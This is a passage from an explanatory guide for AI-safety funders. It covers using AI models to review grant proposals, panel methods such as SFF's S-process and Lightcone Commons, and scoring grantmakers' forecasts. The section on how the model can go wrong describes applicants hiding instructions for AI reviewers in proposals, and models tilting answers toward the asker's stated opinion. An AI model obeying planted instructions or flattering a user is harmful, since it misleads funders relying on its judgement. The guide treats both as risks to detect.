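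But the prompts about beneficiaries, bias and data privacy assume that the grant pays for an AI product. In AI risk research, the team is usually studying an AI system or trying to make it safe. The funder would have to replace the question about beneficiaries with questions about the threat model and theory of change, and the question about growth with one about whether the method will still work on more capable models. It would also have to add a question about counterfactual impact. A prompt about soundness might read: "Write two questions asking the applicant what the planned test would show if the method did not work. Do not summarise the proposal or recommend a decision."

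A funder could try out an AI model on two of its own old proposals and compare the results with the specialists' reviews of those proposals. The published reviews of MIRI's papers are less suitable because the model may have seen them in training and could repeat them.

### What AI reviewers catch

The largest test of AI reviews took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 took less than a day to review all 22,977 papers that reached full review, for under $1 each. The AI reviews had no scores and didn't replace any human reviewer. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current models may do better.

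In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones for spotting technical errors, by 0.67 points on a five-point scale. They also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors and overemphasised minor issues. Of the committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. The most common complaint in written comments was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and significance. The survey was voluntary, and authors may have rated the AI reviews more generously because those reviews couldn't give them a low score.

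Biswas and colleagues also ran a more objective test, using 783 versions of published papers with one error planted in each. A single request for a review caught 43% of the errors, while the conference's system caught 64%. The system examined the paper in five separate passes, on matters such as correctness and significance, then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. It caught 76% of the errors of correctness but only 45% of the errors about significance. Another AI model had written the errors, and real ones may be harder to find.

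*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on six British grant proposals. Reviewing one section at a time worked best. Asking a model to imitate a panel of experts cost more and did no better than a single review, probably because one model playing several experts misses the same things in each role. The feedback was mostly valid but tended to focus on whether proposals complied with the rules.

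A funder should therefore ask the model about one thing at a time, and shouldn't treat a lack of objections as approval. It also needs to know how often the model objects to good work, which the 76% doesn't show. Suppose the model reports a serious flaw in 76% of unsound proposals and an invented 40% of sound ones. If a proposal is equally likely to be sound or unsound before the check, the probability that it is unsound rises to 66% when the model reports a flaw and falls to 29% when it doesn't. A funder can estimate both rates by having a specialist plant flaws in a few old proposals and running the model on the original and altered versions.

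AI can also improve what human specialists write. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the 2025 ICLR conference in which about half of some 45,000 reviews, chosen at random, received private AI feedback. The feedback pointed out vague criticisms and questions the paper had already answered. Reviewers revised 27% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9% in the control group. Researchers who didn't know which versions were revised found the revised ones more informative. The system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, so a current model could very likely do the same job. A funder could use one to find vague criticisms in a specialist's memo, such as "there are some concerns about the data", and draft follow-up questions.

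### Asking for a score

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) compared AI scores with human reviewers' scores on 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The best of six models was Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small Google model from 2025. Its average score across ten differently worded requests had a correlation of 0.26 with the average human score. Given two proposals, it would pick the reviewers' preferred one 57–61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

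The model's scores are a weak signal, but human reviewers' scores are noisy too. The model's scores correlated with a single reviewer's at 0.19, while two reviewers' scores correlated at 0.24. The gap was much larger for members of the final panels, with a correlation of 0.14 between the model and a panellist and 0.38 between two panellists. However, the panellists had already seen the reviewers' scores, which accounts for some of their agreement.

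The test may understate what AI can do. The models received only two sections of each application and had to be small enough to run on a secure offline system. Repeating the request doesn't make up for the lack of a better model, since going from five requests to ten raised the correlation only from 0.24 to 0.26. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that AI might replace one reviewer at the first stage or help pick out the weakest proposals, but they don't think it should replace the panel.

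AI scores also tend to be generous and bunched together. Gemma's scores were higher on average than the reviewers' and spread about a third as widely, so a 4.7 out of 6 from Gemma could be a poor result. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) found that the scores in fully AI-written conference reviews barely separated weak papers from strong ones. Human reviewers who used AI were much less lenient. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model contained phrases such as "highly recommend", although nobody had asked for a recommendation. So did 16 of 50 reviews by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people.

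The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain already uses AI to screen biomedical proposals. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* explains that two human experts look quickly at the proposals the AI scores lowest, and the foundation rejects one without full review only if both experts also think it weak. In one round, the AI flagged 122 of 714 applications and the experts sent 46 of those on to full review, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a summary of a news report.

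Nobody knows how many of the other 76 would have won. Only 34 applications received money that year, so 76 chosen at random would have included about four winners. The foundation could find out more by sending a few rejected proposals to full review each year. It trained its system on past successful applications, and most AI safety funders have too few of these to do the same. A system trained this way will also tend to favour whatever the funder liked before.

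Stanford Impact Labs, which funds social research, describes its use of AI in *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*. Staff ran their usual process, then showed AI reports to the main decision makers before they settled the shortlist. The organisation says the reports raised points that human reviewers had missed and informed decisions on marginal proposals. Following this order would also let a small funder form its first judgement independently of the AI.

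### How the model can go wrong

An AI model's answers may lean towards whatever opinion the question reveals. A funder who writes "I'm excited about this probe, what do you think?" will probably get a more favourable answer than one who writes "I'm inclined to reject this." The simplest test is to ask both ways in separate conversations and discard any judgement that changes. Asking for the best case for the grant and the best case against it is safer still.

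AI models used to be notorious for inventing references. In a sample of 1,356 citations from the AAAI-26 reviews, Biswas and colleagues found that every cited work existed and only one citation had a mistake, a wrong venue. But their system could search the web and checked citations in a separate step. An assistant without search may do much worse, and even a real paper may not support the claim it's cited for.

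Names can also sway a model. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites research in which identical papers were more likely to be rejected when they carried the name of a less prestigious institution. The funder can remove names and employers from the method section before giving it to the model, as with human reviewers.

An applicant can hide instructions to an AI reviewer in a document, where a human reader won't notice them. Sharma and colleagues cite two demonstrations that such attacks can work, and the AAAI-26 organisers kept their exact prompts secret partly for this reason. A funder can check for hidden instructions by converting the document to plain text and reading what the model will receive. Finding any would be a reason to doubt the applicant's honesty. The funder should also not give the model that reads applications access to email, other applicants' files or anything that records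 a decision.

Some AI risk proposals would examine the company that made the model a funder uses to assess them. For example, a funder might ask ChatGPT about a plan to test whether OpenAI keeps its safety promises. Thelwall and colleagues warn that the political priorities of a commercial model's maker can influence its output. That doesn't show that any model gives lower ratings to criticism of its maker, but a funder can check for this bias by replacing the company's name with a rival's and comparing the answers. The funder can also use another company's model, though the two companies may share an interest in avoiding scrutiny.

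Uploading a proposal to examine an AI company to that company's own model could reveal the plan. OpenAI donated the computing for AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference under an agreement not to keep the papers or reviews. A funder without such an agreement should ask the applicant first, or run a model on its own computers. The same applies to proposals that describe tests for dangerous abilities.

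### When AI helps write the proposal

Fluent writing and polished code are weaker evidence of a good applicant now that AI tools can produce them. SwissCore's *Impact of the use of LLMs in proposal writing* puts AI-assisted writing at about 40% by 2024 for firms applying to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Asking applicants to disclose AI use may not help much. DORA (2026) reports from meetings of research funders that AI features in everyday software have made it hard to define what counts as AI use.

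Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, analysed confidential proposals from two American universities. They estimated AI use from the wording of each abstract and compared proposals by the same researcher. Proposals with heavier AI use had a success rate about 4 percentage points higher at the NIH, but there was no detectable difference at the National Science Foundation. At both agencies, their ideas were also closer to what the agency had recently funded. Rewriting abstracts from 2021 with AI hardly changed how distinctive they were, so the ideas themselves had probably become more similar. These are correlations, and researchers may use AI for their more conventional projects.

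An AI reviewer may make this worse. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave AI-written papers higher scores than human-written ones. Sharma and colleagues saw a similar pattern in more than 125,000 pairs of real papers and reviews, but it disappeared once they controlled for paper quality. AI-assisted reviewers were more lenient toward weak papers, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak. A person was usually involved in those reviews, so a funder who gives an AI-written proposal to a model and accepts the score is closer to the situation in *LLM-REVal*.

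AI can also persuade people directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, using models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the first, people rated a British policy proposal before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. The AI shifted their ratings 4.6 percentage points further than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

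The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much was false. The AI's advantage was also larger with people who knew less about the issue.

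A grantmaker reading a proposal is in a different position from a paid survey participant chatting with an AI about policy. A proposal can't respond to its reader, and a grantmaker has more time and more reason to check its claims. But a non-specialist reading about probes knows little about the issue, and an AI-written proposal can easily contain 40 technical claims. Discussing the proposal with an AI assistant brings a funder closer to the experiment's conditions, although nobody has told the assistant to persuade. Most of the AI's effect on opinions in the experiment had faded five to ten months later, which is too late to help a funder who decides within two.

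A funder can remove the advantage of longer proposals by setting a short word limit and asking for the five most important claims, each with a source. It can then check all five, which it couldn't do with 40. A call also helps, because the applicant has to explain the planned test in their own words. The funder shouldn't mark down a proposal just for using AI, because AI may help an engineer with a sound idea but poor English get past a first sift that would once have rejected them.

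## Handing the decision to advisers, panels and funds

Even with paid reviewers, a rubric and an AI model, a funder still has to decide on every grant. A donor with little time can instead pick other people to choose the grants.

### Five ways to delegate

| Arrangement | Who decides | What the donor sees | Cost | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff | The donor or a senior employee, on staff advice | Everything the staff write down | Salaries | The donor sets the rules, but colleagues may protect each other |
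| Donor adviser, such as Longview | The donor, on the adviser's recommendation | Private advice on each grant | Depends on who pays the adviser | The donor has to ask, because little is public |
| Pooled fund, such as the Long-Term Future Fund | The fund's managers | Reports on past grants, sometimes late | A share of the fund's running costs | The managers apply their own rules |
| Regrantors, as on Manifund | Each regrantor alone | A public page for each grant | Little of the donor's time | Outsiders can spot ties, if they look |
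| Panel, as in the S-process | Recommenders propose and the donor decides | Notes, funding priorities and recorded debates | About 10 hours, plus 5% on one platform | Recommenders declare ties and vote on who must stand aside |

Hiring staff gives the donor the most control, but it only makes sense for large donors. Suppose a good grantmaker costs $250,000 a year. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving told job applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year, so the cost would be under 1% of the grants. For a donor who gives $2 million a year, it would be 12.5%.

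An adviser spreads the cost of evaluating AI risk work over several donors, but outsiders may have trouble judging the advice. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* criticises Longview for having no application process and publishing few examples of its grants. A Longview grantmaker agreed that there wasn't great public evidence of useful work, and offered to share much more with anyone strongly considering giving over $100,000 to AI safety. A donor who takes up that offer could ask which recommendations went badly and, since Longview also runs its own funds, how it decides when to recommend them.

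Pooled funds are useful for small grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which the Transformative AI Fund has since replaced, focused on grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. A large donor would struggle to investigate such grants one at a time. But donors to a fund don't choose the grants, and they have to judge the managers by their past grants.

On Manifund, each regrantor has a budget and can spend it without anyone's agreement, so a grant can go out within days. According to the same review, many of the best regrantors seem inactive, and applicants may not realise that nobody with a budget will read their proposal. Someone from Manifund replied that many of these grants go out in the last months of the year, and that critics should judge regrantors by their grants, not their reputations. That is a sensible test, but it couldn't yet be applied to one of the two regrantors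 in dispute, who hadn't made a grant.

A regrantor who decides alone can also fund a friend, or something harmful, before anyone objects. When the FTX Future Fund launched a regranting programme in 2022, its staff screened every grant for conflicts of interest, possible harm and effects on the community. A donor who gives someone a budget can ask a second person to screen grants for the same problems, without asking them to judge whether each grant is a good idea.

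### The S-process step by step

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes recommendations to its funder, mainly Jaan Tallinn, through a method called the S-process. Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it. The S stands for "simulation", according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*. It works roughly like this:

1. An applicant normally has to win a speculation grant first. This is a quick grant from one of 30 to 40 trusted people called speculators. Over 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had one.
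2. The funder and organisers choose six to twelve recommenders. They declare their ties to applicants, and the others vote on whether a tie is serious enough to bar someone from funding that applicant.
3. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant they evaluate, showing how much good each further dollar would do. The curve can fall or stay level but never rise.
4. Recommenders read each other's notes, discuss the applicants they disagree about most, and revise their curves.
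5. The funder reads the notes, can watch recordings of the discussions, and draws a similar curve for each recommender. It shows how much the funder values letting that person direct another dollar.
6. Software hands out the budget in small steps, which were $1,000 each in an earlier round. Each step goes to the recommender the funder values most at that point, and from there to the applicant that recommender values most, given what the applicant has already received.
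7. The funder looks at the result, makes any final adjustments and decides what to pay.

This invented example has a budget of $600,000, two recommenders (Lund and Sato) and three applicants (the probe team, a training course and a theory group). For simplicity, the software hands out $100,000 at a time. The numbers show how much each recommender values each applicant's first, second, third and fourth $100,000.

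| Applicant | Lund | Sato |
|---|---|---|
| Probe team | 9, 7, 5, 3 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Training course | 8, 4, 2, 0 | 8, 4, 2, 0 |
| Theory group | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 7, 1, 0 |

The funder trusts Lund somewhat more, and values letting Lund direct successive amounts at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and letting Sato direct them at 9, 5, 3 and 1. The software then allocates the money as follows:

| Amount | Recommender, with the funder's value | Applicant, with the recommender's value |
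|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | Lund (10) | Probe team (9) |
| Second | Sato (9) | Theory group (10) |
| Third | Lund (8) | Training course (8) |
| Fourth | Lund (6) | Probe team (7) |
| Fifth | Sato (5) | Theory group (7) |
| Sixth | Lund (4) | Probe team (5) |

The probe team gets $300,000, the theory group $200,000 and the course $100,000. At the fifth step, Sato would have preferred to give the course its first $100,000, which Sato rated 8, but Lund had already funded that. Sato rated the next $100,000 for the course only 4, so Sato's money went to theory. The recommenders don't need to agree on what a 10 means. If Sato doubled every rating, the result would be the same, because the software only compares Sato's ratings with each other.

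If the funder swapped the two recommenders' trust curves, $100,000 would move from the probe team to the course, but the theory group would still get $200,000 because Sato ranks it so highly.

Lund could also cheat by pretending to see no value in the course. Sato would then pay for it and have only $100,000 left for theory, and the probe team would get $400,000. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been an SFF recommender four times, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the system to some extent, but only in ways others will notice. He says SFF shuts out people who try. That protection depends on the recommenders knowing each other's views well enough to notice a false one.

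The curves remain useful after the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulated how the recommenders would have allocated more money. An extra $5 million in the round would have brought METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, another $220,000, and an extra $15 million would have brought it another $1.21 million. A donor who trusts the panel can follow these results without joining the process, but should first check whether other donors have since provided the money.

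### Why one enthusiast is enough

If both recommenders had to approve every grant, the theory group would get nothing. Under the S-Process, one supporter among six recommenders could get it money even if the other five opposed it. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* describes the process as designed to favour grants that at least one recommender is excited about over grants that all of them would fund.

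Real rounds show the same pattern. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had three groups of recommenders, the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks, and simulated an extra recommender by averaging everyone's curves. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that the Freedom track recommended $1,002,000 for PIBBSS, a research organisation, while the Main track recommended $12,000 and the Fairness track and the simulated recommender recommended nothing. The Freedom track had three members, so the support may have come from more than one person. The simulated recommender's zero may also mean only that the Freedom track had already met the need.

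Relying on enthusiasts can make sense because a vote tends to reject unusual work. Suppose a project is excellent but strange, and each of six recommenders has a 30% chance of seeing its value. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one sees it is 88%, but the chance that a majority of four or more do is only 7%. Specialists also tend to mark down novel proposals, so requiring a majority would often reject good ones.

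The same arithmetic also supports the case against letting one recommender approve a grant alone. Suppose a project would do harm, and each of six recommenders has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly wanting to fund it. The chance that a majority approves it is about 0.1%, but the chance that at least one person does is 47%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the outcome depends on whoever most overestimates the project's value.

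The rule therefore suits projects whose failure would only waste money. For projects that might do damage, such as publishing a test for dangerous abilities or running an aggressive lobbying campaign, a funder can ask for wider agreement. SFF took a step towards this in 2026, when its organisers asked nine outside organisations about disputed grants.

The funder's own preferences also matter a great deal. Tallinn consulted a varied panel in 2025, but he didn't give its members equal influence. SFF expected the Freedom and Fairness tracks to recommend $2 million to $4 million each, but the Freedom track recommended $13.99 million and the Fairness track $1.8 million. Each track had three recommenders, so the average Freedom recommender directed nearly eight times as much money as the average Fairness recommender.

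### The strain of the 2026 rounds

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) kept its three tracks and added separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It planned six recommenders for the Main track and three each for Freedom and Fairness. SFF estimated that all the rounds together would distribute $20–40 million, but the main round alone ended with $64 million in recommendations.

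The recommenders had about 200 proposals to consider, up from about 120 the year before, but SFF still told them to expect about 30 hours of work. One of them published a critique, *SFF is very suboptimal*, before the results came out. He was asked to glance at 150 to 200 applications in an hour and rate his interest in each, or 18 to 24 seconds per application. He didn't think he had read a single one in full, and says recommenders often relied on AI summaries.

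The critic also thought some recommenders had drawn curves that didn't match their views. One person's curves showed no value in giving any applicant more than $1.7 million. After the critic objected, that person raised some of them. A recommender who thought he might be that person said the figure had made more sense in context, but he agreed with the critique overall. Funders can't easily notice a misdrawn curve, because the software turns it into a precise grant amount with no sign that the recommender meant something else.

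SFF's staff replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals, which would allow at most 36 minutes each, and could divide the work among themselves. They also pointed out that speculators had approved over $8 million in quick grants in April and May, although the main decisions took about five months from the application deadline. Mowshowitz agreed with the criticisms but still thought well of the process. He had spent more than 30 hours on it, and sometimes several times that in other rounds, and still felt short of time.

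The critic guessed that SFF's grants achieve over half the value that a better process could get from the same budget. If he is right, a busy donor would still do much better by following SFF than by leaving the money in the bank for years.

### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Habryka launched a platform that opens the S-process to many donors and tries to fix some of these problems. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) invites anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, with recommendations planned for about 23 October and a new round every three months after that. Applicants must answer four questions. Recommenders, whom the platform calls evaluators, can ignore proposals outside their field.

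When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one is giving away $1 million and would fund the project up to $100,000, and the other is giving away $3 million and would fund it up to $150,000. The first pays $25,000 of the $100,000 that both would fund, and the second pays the other $75,000 plus the final $50,000. Neither gains by waiting to see whether the other pays for everything, at least if both state their preferences honestly.

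Habryka estimates that a donor who already has an evaluator they trust can finish in two or three hours. He recommends about 10 hours for a donor who still has to choose evaluators to trust, and about 50 for one who wants to choose the projects directly. The platform adds 3% to each grant for itself and 2% for the evaluator, with discounts for large donors. On a $400,000 grant to the probe team, that would be $12,000 and $8,000 before any discount. Evaluators earn more when donors give more through them, so they have an incentive to be persuasive and little reason to tell a donor to wait a year.

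Projects that can't wait for a funding round can apply to direct grantors, who have their own budgets. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $50,000, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. A grantor who picks projects that the evaluators later like can keep making grants, while one with unusual taste runs out of money unless a donor adds more. This rewards grantors for predicting what the evaluators will approve as well as for good judgement.

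Letting evaluators specialise makes better use of their time, but it may mean that nobody reads an unusual proposal carefully. The platform's staff give every application an early rating of one to five stars, and busy evaluators will probably open the highly rated ones first. A donor who wants to find unusual projects could ask an evaluator to read 20 low-rated applications chosen at random.

A donor who thinks an evaluator is too close to an applicant can move money away from that evaluator but can't veto grants that other donors make on the evaluator's recommendation. Several evaluators, including Habryka, also run organisations that seek donations, so a donor should ask every evaluator which applicants they work with.

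*Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, by the same critic, compares panels with foundations. A foundation's staff can follow a grantee for years, reason in private about sensitive projects and make conditional grants. They can also decide that a project should exist and look for someone to run it. A recommender who serves for a few months can do little of this. SFF's staff replied that three to six recommenders usually return from one year to the next, and that paid staff and speculators keep some of the knowledge.

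The same post quotes Habryka's answer that foundation staff share a reputation, so they tend to present a united front to the donor, while evaluators with different worldviews criticise each other. The critic is less convinced, because recommenders who compete for a donor's money also have a reason to tell the donor what they want to hear. Both problems are real, and a donor can check for either by reading what evaluators wrote about a grant they disagreed on. If nobody changed their mind or conceded a point, the debate was probably for show.

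### How technical a grantmaker has to be

Jake Mendel makes technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving. In a hiring post in late 2025, he said that his team wanted people who could succeed as researchers, but that most such people don't want to leave research. When he got his own offer, he was the only candidate left. The team had three grant investigators and expected to give over $140 million that year, or about $47 million per investigator.

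In Mendel's account, technical knowledge is most useful before there is a proposal to assess. Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 to run an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger, and eventually made a $1 million grant to Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who founded a company that works on mathematically proving that software is correct. Gross and Agrawal say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. The company later raised money at a high valuation, which reflects investors' opinion of it but doesn't show that it made AI safer. Mendel was advertising a job when he gave this example, so he had a reason to choose a successful grant.

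Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient, wrote in May 2026 that his generalist roles, by contrast, often suit people straight out of university. He named four who had moved a lot of money and helped shape strategy within 18 months. A reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Muehlhauser didn't say how many similar hires had done badly, and the amount of money the four moved doesn't show whether they moved it well. He and Mendel don't really contradict each other, because judging a governance grant may require knowing how a ministry works, while judging a probe requires some idea of how the experiment could fail.

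Muehlhauser was answering an objection from Scott Alexander, whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists as a recommender in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Another Coefficient grantmaker had said that the field needed fairly senior people, perhaps with six or more years' experience. Alexander pointed out that SFF temporarily hires people who may have less experience, and they spend a month or two directing millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same if this works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't.

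Muehlhauser replied that an organisation can need money even when Coefficient likes it. The organisation may want other donors, it may be waiting for someone to investigate a larger grant, or extra funding may do some good but less than Coefficient could do by spending the money elsewhere. He also knew of private reasons to be wary of some of SFF's grantees. He expected his new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders, which takes much longer than responding to applications.

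That reply explains why Coefficient needs more people, but it also supports part of Alexander's point. Giving more to an established group may not require a specialist, especially if another funder has already examined it closely. Muehlhauser thought Coefficient had previously funded many of SFF's grantees, so SFF's part-time recommenders may be relying on earlier work by Coefficient's full-time staff. The recommenders might do much worse with new groups. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient tell SFF why it hadn't funded particular applicants, which would test this and take little effort.

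Some critics think that even Coefficient's technical staff don't know enough. After three calls with the organisation, one wrote that most of its grantmakers lacked a detailed technical understanding of the hardest parts of making AI safe. He thought this was partly because most people who talk to the grantmakers want money for a particular project, which makes it hard to discuss the science openly. He suggested giving regranting budgets to people he would trust to make grants, since many of them don't want to stop doing research.

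Regranting would bring in knowledge from people Coefficient has trouble hiring. But the critic belongs to a school that doubts most current experiments will matter for superintelligence, so he will think people who share that view understand the problem better. An interpretability researcher might know just as much and disagree with him. A funder who hears that a grantmaker "doesn't get it" should ask which grant went wrong as a result, and what the grantmaker would have needed to know to avoid the mistake.

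### Choosing the people who choose

A donor who delegates still has to choose between experts. *An Opinionated Review* overstates how hard it is to judge AI safety grants when it says that the final test is whether advanced AI goes well, which nobody will know until it is too late to use the answer. A donor can find out much sooner whether a project finished or anyone used its results, although a delegate can have a good record on both and still back work that doesn't reduce the risk. Levy's objection also applies, because a donor who finds an adviser through a friend is still relying on the friend's judgement.

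A donor can ask a possible delegate about three past decisions: a grant they regret, a popular project they refused and a project they backed when others wouldn't. Checking whether those projects turned out as the delegate expected doesn't require technical knowledge. It also helps to ask how long the delegate spent reviewing each one, because a delegate with 200 applications may have repeated someone else's opinion.

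Using several delegates is less of a safeguard than it seems, because they often share people and funders and so may make much the same judgements. Tallinn funds SFF and offered $10 million for the first Lightcone Commons round if others matched it. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds most of Coefficient's giving, offered about $5 million. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund each planned to add about $2 million, and Caleb Parikh, who ran both, was also an evaluator. Mowshowitz and Nate Soares of MIRI were SFF recommenders in 2025 and signed up as evaluators for Lightcone.

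That weakens the main argument for the S-process. In the earlier example, there was an 88% chance that at least one of six independent recommenders would see the value of an excellent but strange project. If all six share the same assumptions, and so always see it or miss it together, the chance falls to 30%, the same as for one person.

One funder's exclusions can also shape much of the field. The review says that Moskovitz has ruled out some areas, such as governance groups willing to work with the American right, and suggests that Coefficient publish the grants its staff would like to make but can't. Another donor could ask for that list privately. Some projects on it may be poor choices for other reasons, but the donor would know that Coefficient's staff thought them worth funding.

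A donor can also look for a delegate who disagrees with the rest. Lightcone Commons lets donors bring their own evaluators, so a donor could hire a former safety regulator, or a computer scientist who finds the usual threat models unconvincing, and let them allocate a tenth of the budget. If that person picks the same projects as the other delegates, the agreement is better evidence than another vote from the same circle. If their choices are completely different, the donor should ask both sides to explain one disagreement before deciding how much more to give either.

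## Staged grants, forecasts and a worked decision

A funder that pays for malaria nets can count malaria cases before and after. Over the years it learns which grants work, and so which ways of choosing them work. AI governance funders can't learn this way because they may not find out whether AI causes a catastrophe until it is too late to fund anything else. The head of CAIP made this point when he argued for rubrics.

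Even knowing the outcome wouldn't help much in judging a grant. Suppose a grant lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.99% if it works. The chance of no catastrophe is then 90.01% if the grant worked and 90% if it didn't, so the absence of a catastrophe is almost no evidence about the grant.

Future Matters, a Berlin think tank, found that 13 of 22 major donors who fund charities from their salaries couldn't tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. The 13 included four of the six donors who worked at leading AI companies. The post *AI governance work needs much better monitoring* cites this finding and puts part of the blame on donors, who could ask for better information.

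### Results that arrive sooner

Funders can observe the steps between a grant and a reduction in risk. For a lie detector for AI models, they can find out within months whether the team has built it, then whether outsiders get the same results, and later whether a company installs it and acts on its warnings. The earliest results are the weakest evidence that risk has fallen, because every later step can still fail.

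In January 2024, a regrantor on Manifund gave $190,000 for a set of 3,600 questions that test whether a model has dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, the resulting benchmark, WMDP, became the standard one for research on making models forget such knowledge. Anyone can check this claim by looking at later papers, but researchers' adoption of the benchmark doesn't show that any model in use became safer.

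Manifund also measures success by later fundraising. Its regrantors gave $143,000 in 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with another, Resolution, and won $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that if the early grant had been an investment, it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million budget for all its regranting so far. The regrantors evidently found a group that a much larger funder later wanted to support. But later funding doesn't show whether the research lowers any risk, and the example comes from a fundraising post for which Manifund chose its best results.

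A project can also reach its intermediate goal and still do harm. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* calls this problem "sign uncertainty". Faster AI development, for instance, might bring economic growth that makes politics less hostile, or it might leave less time to make AI systems safe. Open Philanthropy often gave such goals low priority because of this uncertainty. Even a good lie detector could do harm if a company trusted it too much and released a model it would otherwise have held back.

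### Forecasts that someone can check

A written forecast lets a funder learn from its grants before anyone knows the final outcome. It consists of a claim that a stranger could check, a date and a probability, such as "There is a 60% chance that an AI company will have tried the detector on its own model by 31 December 2027." "The detector will probably be useful" is too vague to be a forecast, because nobody could ever show that it was wrong.

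The Brier score measures how far a set of forecasts was from what happened:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a grantmaker gave an 80% chance that a team would hire two engineers, a 60% chance that it would publish a paper and a 30% chance that a company would try its method, and only the hiring happened. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09, and their average, about 0.16, is the score. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. A grantmaker who believes something is 70% likely can expect to score 0.21 by writing 70% and 0.25 by writing 90%.

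Open Philanthropy's grant write-ups have an optional section for such forecasts. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports how they turned out. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 forecasts across all the foundation's causes. Of the 1,345 that were ready to score, staff had marked 743 as true or false. The mean Brier score was 0.217, only somewhat better than giving every forecast a 50% probability.

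The forecasts were mostly well calibrated, meaning that events given a 60% chance, for example, happened about 60% of the time. The clearest exception was events that staff thought more than 90% likely. Only slightly more than half of these happened, although there were just eight of them. In a comment, Prieto reported further tests that gave weak evidence of overconfidence across the whole set of forecasts.

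The bigger weakness was resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. Someone who says 50% before every coin toss is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. Open Philanthropy's resolution was 0.037, on a scale where 0.25 is the best possible. With the same resolution, perfect calibration would have given a score of 0.213 (0.25 minus 0.037), so poor calibration added only about 0.004. To do much better, staff would have had to know more about each grant, and they made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes.

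The person who made a forecast usually also scored it, and may have judged unclear outcomes in their own favor. An investigator who wants a grant approved has a reason to write 90% when they believe 70%. A funder can reduce both problems by having a colleague score the forecasts.

Some of the forecasts would suit a funder without technical knowledge. One gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think the grantee's work "very good" after two years. Another gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, which is a weaker test because the forecaster helps make that decision.

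GiveWell, which has much better data on what its grants achieve, found similar faults in its own forecasts. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 198 forecasts with known results, out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Events that GiveWell considered likely happened slightly less often than it had predicted. Its staff and grantees were also often too optimistic about timelines, and some forecasts came due before anyone had the data to score them. A grantmaker should therefore set a forecast's due date for when that data will exist.

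### Going back to finished grants

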